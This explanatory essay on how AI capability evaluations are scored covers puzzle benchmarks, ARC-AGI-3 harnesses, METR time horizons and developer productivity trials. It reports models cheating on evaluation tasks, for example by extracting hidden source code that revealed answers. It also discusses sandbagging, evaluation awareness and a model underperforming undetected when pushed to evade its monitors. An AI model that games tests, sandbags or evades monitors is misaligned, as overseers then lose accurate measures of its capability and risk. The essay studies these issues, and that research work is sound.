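If c is the number of moves and r is set so that accuracy is 5% at 8 disks, the formula gives 19% at 7 disks, 57% at 6 and 97% at 5. These figures are much closer to Claude's results than those from a constant error rate, though they are an illustration, not a fit to the Apple data. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of their eight tasks well, but its predictions were systematically off on some and failed completely on one.

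If errors build up gradually, the model still couldn't write out a long solution in one go. But that failure would be weaker evidence about its reasoning, because the model would fail in the same way at reversing a long list, which takes little reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues considered a related objection, that the models failed because they choose each token partly at random. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not a build-up of errors, since a model can make mistakes without randomness. The 25 attempts without randomness also provide less evidence than 25 independent attempts would, because the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so the attempts are nearly identical.

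### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers. The model made all 1,048,575 moves in the solution correctly.

Each prompt covered one move and contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position. A program collected several replies and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It threw away replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

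Voting works because it makes rare errors far rarer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The correct answer is then the first to get k votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, so the chance of a million correct moves is about 99.9%. Without voting, the same model's chance would be less than 1 in 10^455.

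The formula assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues checked this. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. They found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This supports the idea that the models in the Apple study struggled more with long answers than with large puzzles, although Meyerson and colleagues used different models and supplied the strategy.

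On Harding and Sharadin's convention, the model is only the trained network, so the flawless 20-disk solution is a capability of the whole system rather than of GPT-4.1 mini. Given the strategy and the position, the network made the correct next move about 999 times in 1,000. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software carried the position from one step to the next and counted the votes. This support included much of the planning and record-keeping that the Apple puzzles were meant to test, so it can't be treated as just a suitable condition, like a good prompt. Context handling in agent benchmarks also raises the question of whether a capability belongs to the model or the whole system.

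Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight. They add that the strategy they supplied is the one language models most often suggest when not given one, so a model could probably have provided it. Their result still refutes the claim that a system built from language models must break down after a few hundred dependent steps. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that claim may matter more than the one about the unaided model, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also build a system around it.

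Voting makes errors more likely on moves that the model usually gets wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied a similar procedure to Checker Jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time, the correct answer is the first to gain a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles by voting, but with 12 it solved only 16%.

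Pushkin and Abbé then had o4-mini predict several moves ahead when its answers disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. The success rate with 12 checkers rose to 56%. Someone who had seen only the voting results might have concluded that the model could not do much better. GPT-5.2, a later model, also had a few very difficult moves, but most were different from o4-mini's, so the difficulty probably comes more from the particular model than from the puzzle.

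### Supplying what the model may lack

Developmental psychologists know this problem from tests on children. A child may understand a story but fail a question about it because the question is hard to follow. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. They found that models scored higher on tests with lower auxiliary demands, and the difference was largest for smaller models with less training.

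A tester can check whether a particular demand caused a failure by removing it and seeing whether the model then succeeds. Shojaee and colleagues removed the need to find a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi by putting one in the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. If finding a method had been their only problem, they should have improved. Together with Lawsen's finding that models can write a program that solves the puzzle, this suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the method. Shojaee and colleagues accept this, but they regard following a procedure reliably as part of reasoning.

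They got the same result for Checker Jumping and took it as evidence of a general weakness in following algorithms. That experiment is less convincing because the method they supplied was to try possible moves and go back when they led nowhere, so the model still had to search. Pushkin and Abbé instead supplied a rule for recognising positions that lead to a dead end, which lets the player choose a good move at every step.

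Pushkin and Abbé also tested the two parts of each step separately. In one version o4-mini only had to choose a move, and in another it only had to write down the board after a given move. In Checker Jumping, most of its errors came from writing down the board. The model often left out a checker when a long row of red ones should have gained one more. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors came from choosing the wrong move. They suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested this. If numbering helped, many of the Checker Jumping failures would turn out to be failures to copy a row of identical letters.

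Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make their moves through a program that refused illegal moves and reported the new position after each one, so the models didn't have to track the disks themselves. A player can always undo a legal move, so a mistake no longer ended the attempt, and small errors should have mattered much less. But the models' performance collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, and they often went round in loops. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns.

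These loops are the best evidence that execution errors are not the whole explanation, because a model following a sound plan would not keep returning to the same positions. The evidence is still limited, because Su and colleagues ran each test only once. Their program also did more than supply the position. It added a growing record of earlier moves to the prompt, which may have made the task harder.

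*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of intervention into a general method. The researchers studied models that handle images and video as well as text, and divided 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones. Where one small task depended on an earlier one, they gave the model the correct answer to the earlier task, a wrong answer or no answer. If the correct answer lets the model complete a later task it had failed, an earlier mistake probably caused the failure. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability that the later task requires.

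In one example, a model got the final question right 27% of the time unaided and 65% of the time when given the answer to one earlier question. That answer removed (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 52%, of the failures. The model was worse at a different earlier question, so a tester who scored each question separately would have picked the wrong one to fix.

Giving 12 models correct earlier answers removed 54% of their errors on tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive, raising accuracy from 41% to 72%. It removed only 25% to 28% of the errors on spatial and temporal tasks. The models had seemed weakest at the cognitive tasks, but with correct earlier answers they did better on those than on the spatial and temporal ones.

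Even wrong answers improved performance on the cognitive tasks in 10 of the 12 models, compared with giving no answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer can still help to structure a task. A tester who supplies only correct answers could mistake this effect for proof that the model had lacked a particular fact, so she should also try wrong answers in the same format.

The method can identify only faults that the tester thought of when she divided up the task. Suppose she had used it on River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three. Even if she had supplied the rules, the position and every safe move, the model would have failed. She would have concluded that it could not plan, although the puzzle has no solution. She needs to check that each puzzle can be solved before she gives it to a model.

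## ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons: one model, several scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Most of what Astra lost with the first harness was therefore due to how that harness handled the model's memory, rather than an inability to work out the games. The lower score is still the right one for comparing Astra with models that ran in the same harness.

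In June, METR had published three estimates of what another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. All three came from the same test runs, and the highest was more than twenty times the lowest. They differed only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a collection of games with several levels each. Each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting and seeing what changes. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games and two private sets of 55. Astra's two scores come from the "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models.

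Ten members of the public try each game, and ARC Prize includes it only if at least two of them finish every level. Every included game therefore has a solution, unlike some of the River Crossing puzzles. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that each game passed this test. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

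A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not a pass rate, because it also depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful tester needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's credit for the level is

(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the tester gets 25% credit. ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the tester's count, when the credit would be 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

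So Astra could have scored 62.7% without failing 37.3% of the games. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than people did would get about the same score. A model that matched people on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth would score 66.7%.

Unfinished games probably explain much of why Astra scored lower with the first harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it reasons before acting, and counted 167 combinations of game and setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at every setting, there were 480 combinations. Astra scored so high with the second harness that it probably solved nearly all of them, which would mean it solved only about a third with the first.

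### What the harness let the model remember

The first harness, which ARC Prize calls Standard, gives every model the same short instructions and no tools. A model's replies stay available to it on later turns, but the private reasoning it produces before each reply does not. Astra therefore had to choose at each turn what to write down.

The second harness, Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. When the record grows too long, it replaces the older part with a shorter version (compaction).

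| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, maximum and high, but this matters little. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% means little. The gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting, which is far too large and consistent to be luck.

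With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, and with one run per setting it is only a guess.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so if every cell takes at least one character, the record can hold no more than 42 pictures. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions. A model that finished that level in the same number of actions would no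 longer be able to see how it had begun.

Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI ran this comparison and has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize saw an effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

### What the lost points show about Astra

Someone who inferred from the 62.7% score that Astra could not work out the remaining games would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Both harnesses used the same network and the same games. The Standard harness had low sensitivity as a test of whether Astra can learn these games about as efficiently as people do. The 62.7% is direct evidence on the narrower claim that Astra can do so while relying only on its own visible notes, and the failures count fully against that claim.

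The Provider Adapter only keeps and condenses what Astra has already seen and worked out. It adds no strategy or other information about the games, so it is much closer to a suitable condition, like a good prompt, although the result could still be an achievement of the whole system rather than the model, as the flawless million-move Tower of Hanoi solution was. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their thoughts between moves.

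ARC Prize has better grounds for excluding harnesses that people designed for particular games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. To score 97.1%, the model must have been able to read the grid and act on it. But the researchers had supplied part of the strategy, which did not carry over to the other game.

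*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. Perception can't explain most of the points Astra lost, because better memory alone recovered them. But the paper's system has to run offline on a single graphics processor, and a system that small may fail for different reasons than Astra did.

### Why the lower score is the like-for-like one

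ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. It thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, though this depends on what one expects of general AI. It also wants to test models from different companies through the same interface, which matters to anyone comparing their scores.

Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The change of harness accounted for the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

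Sol's 38.3% with retained reasoning is not a second fair comparison, because it comes from the public games, whose relative difficulty is unclear. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes them as easier than the private games, while ARC Prize describes them in its testing policy as harder than the semi-private set.

Using the same harness for every model can disadvantage some more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than a model trained to keep thorough notes. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%. The same model scored anywhere from near zero to about 90% depending on the question format, the instructions to reason step by step and the permitted answer length. The ranking of models sometimes reversed.

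These are the extremes, and Jo and Wilson found much smaller effects when they only reworded questions. But the reversals matter for the Standard harness, because a different neutral setup might put the models in a different order. The scores of 62.7% and 7.8% show which model does better in this setup, and only a large gap, such as this one of 55 points, is likely to hold in another. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one, so readers can also compare models when each runs with its own developer's features.

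### METR's three estimates for one model

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

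The horizon comes from a curve that relates success to task length. A simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon, and b controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half for any value of b.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

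METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR drops the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The two higher estimates lie far beyond the longest tasks, so they depend on extending the curve past the data. If b is 1 and a model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is 72 hours. At 95% the horizon is 152 hours, and at 97% it is about 259. A few runs can therefore multiply the estimate, and the model may have cheated in those runs. Dropping the runs in which it cheated also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

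### Ten runs and three verdicts

An invented example isolates the effect of the scoring rule. A model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, tries honestly and fails twice, and cheats four times. The scoring program accepts all four of the cheated results.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Is eight hours within the 50% horizon? |
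|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | 12% to 74% | No |
| Drop | 4 of 6, or 67% | 22% to 96% | Yes |
| Count as successes | 8 of 10, or 80% | 44% to 97% | Yes |

The verdict changes even though the model did the same things in every row. Without cheating, it could have solved the task in anywhere from none to all four of those runs. Its honest success rate over the ten runs would therefore have been between 40% and 80%, and the first and last rows show these limits. Dropping the four runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the other six, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

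A run in which the model cheats is not an attempt at the intended task, so Harding and Sharadin would discard it when judging capability. It can still be weak evidence. Suppose a model cheats in 60% of runs on tasks it can't do and 30% of runs on tasks it can do. One cheating run then lowers the probability that the model can do the task from 0.5 to 0.33. If the model cheats equally often on both kinds of task, the run does not change the probability. A tester who knows neither rate cannot say how much a cheating run should count.

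METR's standard rule is reasonable for judging whether a model will do the job as asked. Someone who needs working software can't use a program that only passes the tests, even if the model could have written one that works. But the rule measures ability poorly when models differ in how readily they cheat. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but part of that ranking may reflect cheating instead of skill.

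METR thinks the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in tasks slightly more often at higher reasoning effort, though the effect varied greatly in size between models. As with a bad prompt, the remedy is to fix the flaw, state the rule more clearly and run the task again. The higher estimates become more credible if Sol then solves the long tasks honestly, and the 11.3-hour estimate becomes more credible if it fails them.

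### Deliberate failure and awareness of being tested

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes it look less capable and may not be obvious from the score. A model can sandbag selectively only if it can recognise from the situation that it is being tested, so researchers also study this ability, called evaluation awareness.

Current models can tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores also depend on elicitation, since using the same questions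 for every model lowered them by up to 0.08.

They did not measure whether awareness changes scores. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. It cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a less worrying result from a study by Knecht and others, in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

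Most of this evidence concerns how safely models behave, not how well they perform on difficult tasks. The clearest evidence of lower capability scores comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic in which one team trained models to underperform on certain tests by at least 10 percentage points. The exercise proves that a model can have a capability and still score low on a test of it, but does not show how often models do this without being trained to.

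A second team had to identify the sandbagging models in a group of five. At first it classified only one correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Once it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. However, training on a single correct example from the test in question was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to its full performance.

This second result matters more for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a developer who can obtain a score close to the model's best doesn't need to know whether the model sandbagged on the original test. Some honest models also improved after training, so improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging, but this didn't make the estimates of what the models could do less accurate. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to sandbag than in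 a model that sandbags without such training, and that ten models built from one base model are too few to estimate how reliable any method is.

Evaluators also read records of the model's reasoning. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what is known about sandbagging comes from such records. Anthropic (2026) had a model check a random sample of 1,000 records from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If such a check found nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of visible sandbagging below about 0.3%, but it would put no limit on sandbagging that left no sign in the record.

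That limitation is becoming more serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mainly from tests in which it gave the model such instructions. Because reasoning can be hard to monitor, a drop in how often a model mentions being tested is also ambiguous. Forkast quotes Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, as warning that the model may be less aware of tests or may merely show that awareness less.

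A third check uses the pattern of answers. On a test with 100 questions and four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right, and it would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low is good evidence of sandbagging, because it suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to do badly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A score at chance therefore does not rule out sandbagging.

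A test is less sensitive if the model might be sandbagging. Suppose a test would otherwise have a sensitivity of 0.9, but there is a 10% chance that a capable model deliberately fails. The sensitivity falls to 0.81, and a failure lowers the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.16 instead of 0.09. The 10% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. If a model that sandbags does so every time, it affects every run, as a shared bad prompt would, and no number of failures could bring the probability below 0.09. Lowering it further would take a different kind of evidence, such as a test after further training.

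*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give Anthropic an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends. The model seemed to recognise the evaluation, so the evaluator decided that the test could not support a conclusion.

### Which score for which purpose

Models' scores are comparable only when they come from the same harness under the same rules. On ARC-AGI-3, those scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For time horizons, the comparable estimate is the one that counts cheating as failure, because METR applies that rule to every model. But Sol's interval, from 5 to 40 hours, is too wide to distinguish it from models with similar estimates.

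A test meant to predict how well a model will work in use should run it with the settings the user will have. Developers can use retained reasoning and compaction through OpenAI's ordinary software interface, so the 99.9% score is more relevant to them than the 62.7% score. But that score still applies only to small games with fixed rules, which ARC Prize cautions lack the complexity of the real world.

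Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how much a less orderly setting can lower agents' scores. They took everyday computer tasks, such as changing a password, and added four hazards. For example, an acquaintance might ask for a change that the user had not approved, or a tool might fail without reporting whether it had completed the action. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% with all four hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Retrying did not make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one try, but solved only 44% of the tasks with hazards in at least one of four tries.

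Lia and Dipta regard the clean score as a ceiling on real performance. Few real tasks will contain all four hazards at once, so 31.3% isn't a forecast of that performance either. A company choosing a model would learn more by testing candidates on its own tasks, in its own software, and counting any cheating as failure.

To put an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator needs the highest performance that someone could plausibly get from it. Even the best score so far is only a lower bound on that performance. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, the 62.7% score would have been falsely reassuring, because anyone could have raised it by turning on two documented settings.

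The upper limit of a time horizon's range matters more than the estimate. When METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be low-risk, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the upper limit was less than a working day. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limit is 40 hours if METR counts cheating as failure. If METR drops the runs with cheating, the limit rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which rules out almost nothing.

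METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR's own test was too uninformative to change the estimate much, so the conclusion rests mostly on this other evidence. That is a legitimate way to reason, but OpenAI, Sol's developer, supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

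Evidence from real use can narrow the bound further. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use with no major incident and no dramatic new demonstration of what the model could do. Such evidence does not depend on any one harness or scoring rule, and millions of users try more prompts than any tester could. But it is available only after release, too late to help decide whether to release the model.

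## Two failed forecasts: developers' speed and a programming benchmark

In early 2025, a group of experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut the time their work took by 24%. In a trial run by METR, they took 19% longer with the tools than without. At the end of that year, the median expert on a forecasting panel expected the best AI model of 2026 to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved 33%. The two forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. Both depended on beliefs about more than the models, such as how people use the tools or how fast AI improves, so a miss does not by itself show that the forecasters misjudged a model.

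### The developer trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI, allowing it for 136 and forbidding it for 110. When developers could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

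The developers' estimates implied that AI would save them 24% of their time. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted average savings of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

A simple comparison of average times makes the tasks with AI 34% longer, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts as a measure of difficulty:

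log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if not. The effect of allowing AI is e^β − 1, or 19% more time. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

That interval barely excludes zero, but it is far from the forecasts. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from no effect and 5.7 from a 24% saving. (A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance.) The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that AI slowed these developers down. METR (2025) says it considered a headline about how developers overestimated their speed-up, because that finding was better supported and more likely to hold in other settings. It kept the slowdown in the headline because that was what it had measured,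 and it did not want its own views about AI to decide what readers saw.

### Which part of the forecast failed

To save a developer 24% of her time, the model has to be able to do a useful part of the work, and she has to judge well when to use it. The forecasters also had to assume that AI would help with this kind of task and that the benefit would show up in hours worked.

Earlier experiments gave their assumption about the tasks some support, because developers had completed set exercises 21% to 56% faster with AI. But those exercises were self-contained, and one only asked for a very basic web server. METR's developers were working on code they knew well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. They complained that the models lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. The trial gives good reason to doubt that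 time savings on small exercises carry over to experts working on large, familiar projects.

It also counts against the assumption about use. Using AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so a developer who always knew when it would help could not have lost time by having it available. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on the AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up the output. Because they believed the tools were saving time, they had little reason to stop. Their judgement was still of some use, since there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected the largest savings.

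The trial can't show whether more practice would have helped. One developer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and was roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding that developer's tasks changed the estimate for experienced users from a 25% speedup to about zero.

The time measurements seem accurate. The developers reported their own hours, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, their reports showed a 24% slowdown and the recordings showed 25%. But hours may not capture all of the tools' benefit. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If people accept slower work because it is easier, a forecast of time saved will fail even though the tools are worth having.

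Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear evidence either way for the other ten, and they warn that the trial was too small to test so many causes separately. The assumptions about use and about the kind of task look weakest, and the trial provides much less evidence about the model's own skill.

### Passing tests and saving time

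METR had earlier estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take people an hour. One might expect such a model to help with the trial's tasks, many of which took about an hour. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. These tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average.

The model passed all the tests written by the original developers in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. In the simple time-horizon formula, with b set to 1, a one-hour horizon implies a 43% success rate on tasks that take 1.3 hours. The benchmark result therefore held up on the trial's material when success meant passing automatic tests.

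Reviewers then read 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The automatic scoring does not check for tests or documentation, which large projects require.

These defects explain only part of the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one of the 15 attempts, compared with about 78 minutes for a whole task. A developer would therefore save time unless prompting the model, waiting for it and understanding its code took more than 36 minutes. But the reviewers made these estimates while looking at the finished human solution, which a developer would not have, and METR calls them very rough.

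METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March, based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected 32% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted, so some of the rejections reflect reviewers' differing tastes. After allowing for this, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring.

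METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do, because each had a single attempt, without the chance to respond to criticism that a human contributor would normally get. Many of the rejected changes might have been acceptable with better prompts or a round of feedback. The result does confirm that a benchmark score is not a reliable measure of the share of real work a model can finish.

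The trial is weak evidence against the benchmark scores, because a slowdown is probably not much less likely if the scores are right than if they are wrong. Suppose the slowdown had a 30% chance if Claude really passes the tests as often as reported, and a 40% chance if the reported rate is inflated. Someone who was 90% sure of the benchmark result before the trial should then be 87% sure after it. These figures are invented, but the change is small whenever the two probabilities are close together. Confidence should fall much more in a claim that Claude could produce finished, acceptable code for these projects in one attempt, mainly because of the reviewers' findings.

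### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI cut the returning developers' task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

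Both intervals include zero, but the change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. If we treat the 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% saving as independent estimates, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors. The interval for the returning developers also includes the 24% saving that the original group had forecast, so that forecast, though wrong for the tools of early 2025, may have been roughly right for the tools of a year later.

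METR nevertheless considers the new data unreliable, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer reported not submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

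An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she withholds from the trial four of the tasks that AI speeds up, AI reduces the total for the remaining six from 12 hours to 11. The measured saving is then 8%, even though she recorded every hour correctly.

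Becker and colleagues had listed this kind of bias as a possible problem in the first trial, though they saw little sign of it. It makes AI look less helpful than it is, so it can't explain why the second trial's results were more favourable. METR therefore thinks that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but treats its data as very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers. The estimated saving rises from 6% overall to about 20%, but only under assumptions chosen to favour large savings.

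The measurements also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and could not say how long the first task had taken. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

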